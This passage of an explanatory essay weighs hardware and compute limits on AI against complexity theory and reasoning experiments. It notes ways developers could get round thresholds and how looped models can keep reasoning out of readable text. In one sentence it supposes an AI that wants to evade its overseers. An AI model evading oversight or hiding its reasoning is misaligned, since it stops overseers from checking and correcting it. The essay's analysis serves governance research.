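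The gap might be much wider with today's methods. One of Cogliati's commenters thinks MIRI believes that nobody can currently build an ethical AGI on any amount of hardware. In that case a higher limit would be no safer, and it would be sensible to keep the limit low until someone learned how to build one. Cogliati replies that the ethical minimum refers to a physical constant, the least hardware an ethical AGI would need with the best possible technology. But that constant is little help in deciding where to set a limit now, when nobody knows how to get near it.

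The argument also concerns what happens if somebody builds an AGI, and a limit affects whether anybody does. The overall risk is:

chance that someone builds an AGI × chance that it is unethical if they do

Suppose that under a high limit the chance of someone building an AGI is 80%, and that 10% of AGIs would be ethical, a figure Cogliati uses as an illustration. The risk of an unethical AGI is then 80% × 90% = 72%. If the limit were lowered into the gap, every AGI would be unethical, so the lower limit would increase the risk only if the chance of building an AGI stayed above 72%. If it reduced that chance to 50%, the risk would also fall to 50%, and the lower limit would be well worth having. The gap matters more to people who expect a larger share of AGIs to be ethical. If that share were half, the risk under the high limit would be only 40%, and the lower limit would have to reduce the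 chance of building an AGI to below 40% to be safer.

A limit below both minimums avoids the problem, since no AGI of either kind could run. But Cogliati agrees with Byrnes and Yudkowsky that a current high-end PC can probably run an AGI, so a limit that low would ban a great many ordinary computers. Cogliati also recognises that MIRI probably meant its limit of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of 16 H100s, to prevent superintelligence rather than AGI. This weakens the claim that an AGI in the gap would always be fatal. An unethical AGI that barely fits on its hardware might be too weak to do much damage, which is what Bostrom hoped to achieve by stunting.

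### What builds up while a limit lasts

The overhang argument began as a reason to build AGI sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that an early start would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The reasoning, as Byrnes explains it, is that once somebody discovers how to make an AGI, the method can run almost immediately on every suitable existing chip. Having more chips, owned by more people, makes the change faster and harder to govern.

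A cap on training could have the same effect. Suppose a cap lasts four years, during which the world's stock of chips grows tenfold and better methods cut the computation needed for any given ability to a tenth. When the cap ends, a developer could do the equivalent of a training run a hundred times larger than before. Without the cap, developers would have built intermediate systems, and people could have learned from the failures of each one before the next arrived.

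Stopping chip production, as Barnett and his colleagues at MIRI suggest, would remove half of this problem. In the example, the jump would shrink from hundredfold to tenfold. The restrictions on research that MIRI proposes are meant to reduce the rest, though they would be much harder to enforce.

Governments could also lift the cap gradually. If they let effective computation double every six months, a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, with time to test systems along the way. They would have to count better methods as part of the increase. A gradual plan would not help if the cap ended because a treaty collapsed, which is when a sudden jump is most likely. The MIRI draft's exit rules are meant to prevent this, but a government determined to race might ignore them.

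The jump in ability when a cap ends also looks less alarming when compared with having no cap. Without one, developers would have been using the extra chips and methods all along, so when the cap ends they can at most catch up with where they would have been. AI would reach each level of ability later, or at worst at the same time, but would pass through the last few levels much faster. Whether this is better depends on how much people can learn about safety from weaker systems. If the important lessons come only from systems close to the dangerous level, a cap followed by a jump could waste most of the time it gained.

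Hardware may also limit the gains from better methods. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one participant expected software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before further progress needed slow, expensive changes to hardware, and was most concerned about a gain of roughly a hundredfold over six to twelve months. Another objected that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is hard to reconcile with intelligence growing smoothly with computation. If the objection is right, even a tenfold jump could be dangerous.

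Byrnes gives the overhang argument little weight for a different reason. By his count, people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s when he wrote, and if one is enough for an AGI, the overhang exists whatever governments do next. In that case limits would not create the overhang, but most of them would also seem futile.

### Operations as a measure of risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, disputed the assumption that more computation means more danger. She concluded that the EU and US reporting thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

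Much of her evidence is about small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes this to cleaner data and to better training methods, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output.

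These comparisons show less about thresholds than they seem to, because thresholds are based on the number of training operations, not parameters. Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on ten times as much text takes about the same number of operations. The leaderboard is still good evidence that model size is a poor guide to ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* grants that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but says the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear in those models first.

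Hooker also found many ways to get around a compute threshold. A developer can start from somebody else's model, or combine several models that are each below the threshold. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could avoid by keeping that data under half of the total. One biological model had already exceeded this lower threshold sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. The compute count also doesn't reflect whether a model has had safety training.

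Better rules could fix some of this, as Aguirre's do for models built on earlier ones. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, that would be under 4 × 10²² FLOP and within MIRI's limit on post-training. The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could do that fine-tuning in a month.

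Computation used after training is harder to deal with. Hooker pointed out that a model can improve greatly by reasoning for longer or by choosing the best of several answers, and training thresholds ignore both. This matters more now that developers rely on long chains of thought. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), it threatens the whole approach of training thresholds, because a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it. There are limits to this, since a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. The same paper suggests adding a second, lower threshold to catch some of these systems. Counting the computation used to run a model would be awkward, because the total would depend on what each user did with it.

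Hooker's remaining objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so any fixed threshold is arbitrary and could cover no models at all or more than regulators can handle. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's 10²⁵. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, along with a risk index that combines several measures. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommended that policymakers use thresholds that change over time.

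Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) accepts that progress in hardware and software will erode many such rules over time. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds encourage this erosion by giving companies another reason to use less compute. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats a threshold as one tool among many, to use alongside tests of what models can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) likewise describes it as a simple, imprecise way to choose which models to examine more closely.

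This is a good defence of a reporting rule, where a mistake about a harmless model means some tests and paperwork for its developer. It is a much weaker defence of a ban, which would stop the harmless model and let through a dangerous one that needed less computation. Hooker's adjustable threshold would not help a ban either, because it would rise as models grew, and the purpose of a ban is to stop them growing.

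## Can serial steps do the work of parallel hardware? What the theory proves

Much of the sceptics' case depends on a small machine being able to do a large one's work if it has enough time. In principle it can, because a single processor can reproduce any parallel computation by doing its parts one after another, though this takes longer and sometimes needs a lot of memory. Parallel hardware probably can't always replace serial steps. Most computer scientists believe that there are long serial computations that no feasible amount of parallel hardware could shorten much, but nobody has proved it.

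A developer can therefore get around a limit on chips by taking longer, but may not be able to get around a limit on serial speed by buying more chips.

### A thousand plans on one processor

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 plans and picks the best. Each plan takes 50 steps, and each step depends on the one before. The AI then compares the plans in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes 999 comparisons over 10 rounds. The work (W) and the depth (D) are:

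W = 1,000 × 50 + 999 = 50,999

D = 50 + 10 = 60

One processor needs 50,999 steps. For a machine with p processors, Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved a bound that people usually write as:

time ≤ W/p + D

With 1,000 processors, this comes to 51 + 60 = 111 steps. Brent's own version, D + (W − D)/p, is very slightly lower.

The proof divides the computation into D stages so that no operation depends on another in the same stage. With p processors, a stage of s operations takes s/p steps, rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds less than one step per stage, so the total is less than W/p + D.

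The bound is a maximum, and the real time can be lower. In this example, 1,000 processors could take one plan each and finish in 60 steps, because no stage has more than 1,000 operations. For the same reason, a million processors would also take 60 steps. A hundred processors would take 517 steps, compared with a bound of 570.

In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs call the ratio W/D the parallelism of a computation. Here it is 850, the largest speedup that any number of processors could give. If each step took a second, 1,000 processors would finish in a minute and one processor would take a little over 14 hours. A regulator who removed 999 of the processors would delay the AI's plan by about 14 hours but would not change it.

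These sums favour the parallel machine because Brent leaves out the time needed to fetch data, store results and send messages between processors. Blelloch and Maggs point out that no real machine gives all its processors instant access to a shared memory. The omitted time hardly matters for the 1,000 plans, which need messages only in the ten rounds of comparison, but it matters a great deal for a language model split over many chips, as the calculation by Davies and colleagues showed.

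### When memory is the obstacle

A single processor can work through the 1,000 plans one at a time, keeping only the best plan so far and the one it is working on. If each plan takes up 1 GB, 2 GB of memory is enough, while the parallel machine would hold 1,000 GB of plans at once.

This stops working if the plans exchange results. Suppose every step of a plan also uses the latest result from one other plan. The processor can no longer finish plan 1 before it starts plan 2, because the second step of plan 1 might need the result of the first step of plan 700. It has to move all 1,000 plans forward by one step before it moves any of them forward by a second, and keep all of them in memory throughout.

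The processor could recalculate results whenever it needed them instead of storing them, but this would take far too long. A result at step 50 depends on two results at step 49, which depend on four at step 48, and so on back to 2⁴⁹ at step 1. Most of these are repeats, but a processor that stored almost nothing would have to recalculate them every time, taking about 2⁵⁰ steps, or 10¹⁵, for a single plan. A memory limit on one machine therefore hampers the simulation of a cooperating team much more than it hampers a series of separate attempts.

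Language models that cooperate by writing to each other partly escape this, because text is compact. At the 160 kB per token estimated for Llama 3-70B, 1,000 copies that had each written 10,000 tokens would need 1.6 TB for their stored context, but only about 40 MB for the text. One chip could keep just the text and rebuild each copy's context by rereading it, which would take the H100 in the earlier example about 1.4 seconds per copy. But it would have to do this for every copy after each round of messages, adding about 23 minutes each time.

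### Why the reverse probably fails

To replace serial steps with parallel hardware, somebody has to find a method with less depth. This is sometimes possible even when the steps look strictly serial. Take an expression with many nested brackets:

a + b × (c + d × (e + f × (g + …)))

The obvious way to evaluate a nested expression is to start at the innermost bracket and work outwards, one operation at a time. Brent found a way to work on the inner and outer halves at the same time. One group of processors evaluates the inner half. Another group uses x to stand for that unknown result and reduces the outer half to the form Ax + B. Once the first group has found x, one multiplication and one addition give the answer. Each group can split its own half in the same way.

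Brent proved that p processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression with n numbers, including expressions with division, in at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p steps. With 1,000 numbers, the obvious method takes 999 steps. 1,000 processors take at most 50, though they may do up to ten times as much arithmetic in total.

To show that a problem is really serial, one would therefore have to rule out every possible shortcut, including those that nobody has thought of. Complexity theorists approach this by sorting problems according to how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n:

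- **P** contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
- **NC** contains the problems that many processors can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. The number of processors may grow as a power of n.

For a million items, log₂ n is about 20, so (log₂ n)² is about 400 steps, compared with a million steps to handle the items one at a time.

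Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do all the others' work in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. Liu and colleagues, who call NC "TC", define an inherently serial problem as one outside NC. They assume that P contains such problems, and they acknowledge that their way of separating serial from parallel problems would fail if it doesn't.

The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from a diagram of its logic gates and the values of its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order. A fast parallel method for all circuits would also provide one for every other problem in P, so NC would equal P. Researchers have identified many P-complete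 problems and found no such method for any of them, which is a large part of why they doubt one exists.

Even if NC and P are different, parallel hardware can still help with a P-complete problem. A method that cut the number of steps from n to √n would reduce a million steps to a thousand, which would be very useful in practice. It would not put the problem in NC, however, because √n eventually outgrows every power of log n.

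Parallel hardware could also, in principle, replace a serial chain by brute force. Suppose a chain has 50 steps, each with two possible results, which makes 2⁵⁰ possible histories. A separate group of processors could take each history and check all its steps at the same time. The correct history is the one in which every step follows from the one before. But this would take about 10¹⁵ groups of processors, and every extra step doubles the number. Liu and colleagues therefore treat such exponentially large solutions as impractical.

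### What a transformer can do in one pass

A third class, TC⁰, contains problems that need even less depth than most of NC. Circuits can solve them with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and can take any number of inputs. These gates are more powerful than the two-input gates that researchers use to measure opaque serial depth, which need more steps to add up a longer list. TC⁰ lies inside NC, and NC lies inside P. Researchers believe that each class is smaller than the next, but they haven't proved this.

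A transformer that answers in a single forward pass falls within TC⁰ if it stores its numbers with limited precision. It can combine information from thousands of tokens at once, much as a majority gate combines thousands of inputs, but its number of layers stays the same as the text gets longer. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them in this class.

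A model with a fixed number of layers probably can't work out, in a single pass, where each of five cups ends up after an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. The problem is only mildly serial. Any two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a parallel machine could combine 1,000 shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. But the number of rounds needed grows with the number of shuffles, while the number of layers stays the same.

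*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) gives the harder example of deciding whether a set of grammar rules allows a particular sentence when the rules are part of the input, which is P-complete for a common type of grammar. A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can solve this problem, but if the usual conjectures hold, no fixed transformer can solve it in one pass for inputs of every length.

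### What written steps add

A model with 96 layers can read 32,768 tokens in 96 consecutive layer steps. Liu and colleagues calculate that it needs 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 consecutive steps to write that many tokens.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a model gains from these steps by comparing it with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. A Turing machine is slow, but it can run any program. A transformer can imitate T of its steps by writing about T tokens. The tokens record what the machine has written and where it has moved. On each pass, the transformer looks back through them for the symbol at the machine's current position and works out the next move.

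As a result, a transformer can solve every problem in P if the number of tokens it may write grows as a power of n. It can't solve anything outside P with that many tokens, because an ordinary computer could carry out the same passes in a polynomial number of steps. Liu and colleagues cite Li et al. (2024) for a similar result.

Serial steps can reproduce any parallel procedure, so a single model can carry one out by writing the steps in sequence. It could draft the 1,000 plans one after another and keep track of the best. If each step took ten tokens to write, the job would take 510,000 tokens, or about three hours at the H100's speed of 48 tokens a second. With enough hardware to run 1,000 streams at once at that speed, it would take about 12 seconds.

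The model would also have a memory problem that the simple processor didn't. Its stored context would include all the plans it had rejected, and at 510,000 tokens it would take up about 82 GB, more than the H100's entire memory. The software would have to start a new text for each plan and copy in only the best plan so far.

Very short chains of thought add little. A transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of tokens it writes grows only as fast as log n. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem that so few steps would help solve, but they found that a number of tokens proportional to n or n² overcomes some of the known limitations.

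Beyond that point, longer chains still let a model solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that some problems need more than n tokens but no more than n¹·⁰¹, ignoring constant factors. The same is true for larger budgets and for any exponent above 1. The proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, such as the one that NC and P differ.

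Their starting point is an established theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. They combine it with the links between transformers and Turing machines:

1. A Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens in about t³ steps or fewer.
2. A Turing machine with t⁹ steps can solve some problems that it can't solve with t³.
3. A transformer can imitate those t⁹ steps by writing about t⁹ tokens, so it can solve some problems that it couldn't solve with t.

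Le and colleagues then lower the exponent from 9 to just above 1 by adding meaningless symbols to the input, which changes the number of steps relative to the input's length. Their proof shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't identify a useful one. Still, it means that a strict cap on the length of a chain of thought would make some problems impossible for a model to solve, not just slower.

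### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Writing is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to give a model more computation without it. One way is padding, or adding blank tokens to the prompt. The model can process the blanks all at once, along with the rest of the prompt, and each one adds some computation. For example, a model could check whether any two numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero by using a separate blank for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. Checking every set of three would take a million blanks.

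Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a transformer with enough blank padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Padding lets the model make full use of its fixed depth but adds no serial steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that this result barely depends on the type of attention or the model's width, but depends more on numerical precision. If precision doesn't grow with input length, the model can solve only the problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

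Looping adds serial steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that repeating some of the layers about log₂ n times is enough to solve the cups problem and to decide whether a route connects two points in a network. Neither problem is likely to be in TC⁰.

For the network, the model first marks every pair of points that have a direct link. On each loop, it joins pairs through a third point. If there is a route from i to k and another from k to j, there is one from i to j. Each loop doubles the length of the routes the model can find, so ten loops are enough for a network of 1,000 points. With the layers before and after the loops, that makes only 38 layers. The model needs so few layers only because it checks every combination of i, j and k in parallel, which takes n³ blanks for n points, or a billion for 1,000 points.

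| Added to a transformer of fixed size | Problems it can solve | Are the extra steps in text? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Within TC⁰ | No extra steps |
| Blanks, up to a power of n | Exactly TC⁰ | No |
| Written tokens, about log n | Within TC⁰ | Yes |
| Blanks, plus loops up to a power of log n | Exactly NC | No |
| Written tokens, up to a power of n | Exactly P | Yes |

These results are useful for deciding what a limit on unreadable computation should cover. If NC and P are different, developers can't replace all long written reasoning with blanks, however many they use, or with a number of loops that grows only as a power of log n. They would need far more loops, but one loop per written step would be enough, as Saunshi et al. proved.

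But even a few loops can remove a lot of reasoning from the text. The obvious way to track 1,000 shuffles in writing is to note the position of the cups after each one. A looped model could do the same job in about ten loops, a modest increase in depth, and write down only the answer.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Liu and colleagues use this theory to make a claim about AI in general. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that more parallel computation alone is not enough for many important problems, and that further progress will require more serial computation. They suggest it applies to simulating physical systems, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions.

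The evidence is strongest for physical systems. Suitably arranged balls that bounce off walls and each other can carry out any calculation a computer can. A fast parallel method for predicting all such systems would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Liu and his co-authors also construct decision problems in which finding even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial. This shows that such problems exist, but not that the decisions a business or an army faces are like them.

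Their case for mathematical questions is weaker. They compare a school word problem to the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. In that problem, one result can feed into many later calculations. If each result feeds into only one, the calculation is an expression of the kind Brent studied, and parallel processors can complete it much faster. A typical word problem also has few steps.

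Some AI designs, such as state-space models, are less serial than they look. A state-space model carries a running state from one token to the next, but the main types update it in such a simple, linear way that a computer can combine many updates in advance, rather like Brent's Ax + B. Liu and colleagues report that these models also stay within TC⁰ in a single pass.

They prove something similar about diffusion models, which start from random noise and improve an answer over many rounds. If one round is in TC⁰, so is every problem the model can solve reliably, even with unlimited rounds. This is because a well-trained model gets close to its final answer after a fixed number of rounds, and further rounds add little. The proof assumes that the range of possible answers doesn't become more complex as the problem grows. It also concerns models that gradually remove noise from continuous numbers.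 DiffusionGemma revises blocks of tokens instead, so the proof doesn't settle how serial it is.

If the hypothesis is right, limiting the number of chips is a poor way to limit an AI's reasoning. Liu and colleagues urge hardware designers to build processors that take consecutive steps faster and spend less time moving data, whereas a limit on memory bandwidth would have the opposite effect.

### What the theorems leave out

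Complexity classes ignore constant factors and treat n and n³ as equally manageable. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of thought of n³ tokens is a billion tokens long, and a single stream on the H100 would take about eight months to generate it. One chip can in theory do the work of a thousand, but a limit on hardware might only need to cause a delay of that length.

The classes can also make a fixed depth look more restrictive than it is, because they describe inputs of unlimited length. A real model has a maximum. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer needs at most 4 log₂ n + 5 layers to track n shuffles, with the logarithm rounded up. For 262,144 shuffles, the logarithm is 18:

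4 × 18 + 5 = 77 layers

Llama 3-70B has 80 layers, so a model of that depth could in principle track more than a quarter of a million shuffles without writing out intermediate steps. Even when a problem is outside TC⁰, a limit on depth can't be counted on to block it if the dangerous version is short enough to solve with the layers a model already has.

Most of these results are also about the worst case. A problem counts as inherently serial if no fast parallel method works for every possible input, but there may be one that works for nearly all the inputs people care about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a parallel method might give an approximate answer that is good enough. This gap is serious if the aim is to prevent harm, because an AI that wanted to evade its overseers would need only one plan that worked in its own situation, not the best plan or a method of finding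 plans in every situation.

The proofs about what transformers can do show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them. Liu and colleagues looked for a theorem about serial and parallel computation in training and tried to prove one themselves, but write, "We failed." The proofs also simplify the model. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, assume that attention goes only to the highest-scoring tokens and that precision increases with input length.

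They did test whether training finds the solution to the cups problem. They trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, with each shuffle drawn from 60 possible rearrangements of five objects. For each design, they recorded the longest sequence it could track with at least 95% accuracy, using the best of several training runs. Some models varied in depth, from 6 to 24 layers, and others had 6 layers and varied in width, from 128 to 1,024.

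Depth helped far more than width. About 4.8 extra layers doubled the length of the sequence a model could track, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction, while doubling the width added only about 7 shuffles. By the formulas Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their results, a model with 24 layers can track roughly 310 shuffles, and a model with 6 layers would need a width of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to do the same. That width is far beyond any they tested, so the figure is only a rough indication of how poorly width substitutes for depth on this task.

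Training found a solution here because the task is simple and examples are unlimited. Padding has been harder to use in practice, and Merrill and Sabharwal describe the results of earlier attempts as mixed. For planning or scientific research, nobody knows how much depth the best method needs or whether training would find that method.

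## One long line of reasoning against many short ones: the experiments

Researchers have also tested how well serial and parallel reasoning can replace each other in working models. Most tests give a model a fixed token budget and compare one long chain of thought with several short ones that share the budget. The software then chooses among the short chains' answers, either by taking the most common one (majority voting) or by looking for one that passes a check (best-of-n).

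The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time to generate. The H100 in the earlier example would write six chains of 4,096 tokens side by side in about 85 seconds, but would need about eight and a half minutes to write as many tokens in one chain. The researchers limited tokens rather than hardware, so most of their results are about how to use a fixed number of tokens. The results are still relevant to two kinds of hardware limit. A developer with few chips and plenty of time would want to know whether one long chain can match many short ones. If the developer instead had many slow chips and a deadline, the relevant question would be whether many short chains can match one long one.

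### Finding a route

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a puzzle for *Let Me Think!* on which one long chain of reasoning outperforms many short ones by a very large margin. The model reads a list of links between numbered points, then a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached from the start. The route passes through a series of junctions. From each junction, one path leads to the next in three links, another leads there in five, and a third is a dead end.

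A model that can't see far ahead has to guess at each junction. It has three choices at the first and four at each later one, because one of those leads back. The chance of guessing the short path at all d junctions is:

1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d−1))

With three junctions this is 1 in 48, and with five it is 1 in 768.

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on the puzzle. Some learned from examples showing only the shortest route, and others from examples showing a full search, including the wrong turns. On puzzles with five junctions, the models trained on full searches always found a valid route, and those trained on shortest routes never did.

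Many short attempts can make up for this, but only with far more computation. In tests with three junctions, the success of repeated short attempts closely followed the formula. By that formula, reaching a 90% chance of at least one correct route takes about 110 attempts with three junctions and 1,770 with five. The 1,770 attempts would list about 28,000 points in total, while a full search never needs to list more than 51. When the researchers gave the searching model a fixed total number of tokens, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones.

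Three language models with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1) showed the same pattern under majority voting on a two-junction puzzle. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do much better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting barely helped with shorter chains of reasoning but became useful with longer ones.

This result does matter for restricted hardware, because a slow chip and a deadline together limit how long a chain of reasoning can be. The H100 in the example would write 1,000 tokens in 21 seconds. With an eighth of the memory bandwidth, it would take nearly three minutes. On this puzzle, an AI with less time than that couldn't compensate by running more copies, but an AI that could wait three minutes would do as well as on the faster chip.

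A model can also learn through training to write longer chains without anyone showing it how. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned to write fairly direct routes and retrained it several times on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, its success rate on three-junction puzzles had risen from 21% to 92%, and its chains had become longer.

The puzzle was built to be serial, and Mirtaheri and colleagues say that their results apply only to the setting they studied. Other tasks provide some support. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B on a long step-by-step task. At each turn, the model either wrote a chain of thought or gave as many direct answers as the same number of tokens allowed, with the final answer chosen by vote. Voting did not perform as well as the chain of thought.

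In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) measured how much writing out the steps changes models' scores on ordinary tests. The study used three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 800 questions from each test. Writing out the steps raised scores on two sets of mathematics problems by 54 to 68 percentage points. It added 0 to 4.6 points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Results on programming ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 23, depending on the model.

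However, the chain of thought could run to 2,048 tokens, while direct answers to the mathematics problems had at most 64. Kurtulush did not test many direct answers with the same total number of tokens, so the study is evidence that mathematics needs written steps, but it doesn't show that parallel attempts can't replace them. The study's theoretical labels, which sort the tests by how serial they are, are also questionable. Kurtulush had a separate model check the type of computation in each question, and agreement scored only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and the target was 0.7.

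### More steps than a problem needs

Extending a model's reasoning can eventually make it less accurate. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lengthened chains of reasoning by replacing the marker that ends them with the word "Wait". They tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In one case, accuracy rose from 82% to 87% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70% at about 16,000. Splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among several independent chains and taking a vote gave accuracy up to 22% higher than using one extended chain.

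Other studies found similar declines without forcing the model to continue. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted the full-sized model's attempts at competition problems by length, and found several problems on which accuracy rose with length and then fell. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled many chains for each question and found that the shortest were correct more often than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. These results don't prove that length causes mistakes, since a model may write more because it hasn't found a way to solve the problem.

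Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open-weight models, each with at least 20 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine separate chains of up to 4,096 tokens each, and a vote among them decided the answer. In the serial version, the model had the same number of tokens but tried to improve on its earlier attempts, which it could see. The serial version scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on one year's competition problems, where it scored 76.7% with six serial attempts and 30% with six parallel ones. On the science questions, most gaps were under five points.

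The 4,096-token cap may partly explain the size of the largest gaps. A parallel chain that reached the cap before finishing a hard problem had to stop, while the next serial attempt could continue the unfinished work. The results are also less consistent than one would think from the count of 43. Sharma and Chopra report that GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.7% with six serial attempts at the 2024 competition, but in a separate comparison of vote-counting methods, the same set-up never scores above 56.7%, which was the model's score with parallel attempts.

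Much of the disagreement between these studies could be explained if each problem needs some minimum length of reasoning. Chains shorter than that all fail, so voting among them achieves little. Once a chain is long enough, extra steps help less and less, and using the tokens for a new attempt may work better. The 32-billion-parameter models showed this pattern on the route puzzle, and Mirtaheri and colleagues also concluded that parallel attempts work better once chains are long enough. The small models in the "Wait" experiment were probably already past the minimum length, while some of the chains that Sharma and Chopra cut off at 4,096 tokens probably hadn't reached it.

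A model that keeps revising its own work tends to get stuck. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of repeated revision with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games. By the fourth round, an average of 53.8% of runs (range 23% to 89%) had settled into a group of similar answers that they were unlikely to leave. Sometimes the group contained only wrong answers, even though another run of the same model had found the right one.

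Switching between two different models reduced the share of runs that got stuck early by 21 percentage points, because one model may not get stuck on the same answers as the other. Runs that switched also produced correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than parallel attempts did. But Rance and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts, not the same number of tokens. They also counted a problem as solved if a correct answer appeared at any stage, so a user would still have to recognise which answer was correct.

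A developer with one chip and a lot of time may therefore get worse results from running a single chain of reasoning for days than from making a thousand separate attempts one after another.

### One agent or several

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, often with tools such as a web browser. Agents can work as a team by sending each other messages, which lets them divide up a job as well as vote on the answer.

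*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and the software simply joined their results. The other three used a coordinator, a debate between equals, or both. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six tests, with 260 combinations. The table gives the single agents' average score on five of the tests, and how much higher or lower the teams scored as a percentage of that average.

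| Test | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth test, which used command-line tasks, independent agents scored 2% higher than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator scored 19% lower. The average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

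The finance work can be done in parallel, while the planning work is serial. To analyse a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and then makes the wall. A team with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were barely necessary.

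The budgets in these comparisons were only loosely equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of turns, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which caps tokens in its own tests, notes that the single agents in Kim's study took 7.2 turns on average, while the teams with a coordinator took 27.7. Some of the teams' gain in finance may therefore come from doing more work, and a single agent that kept working might have closed part of the gap. The planning result is more convincing, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens.

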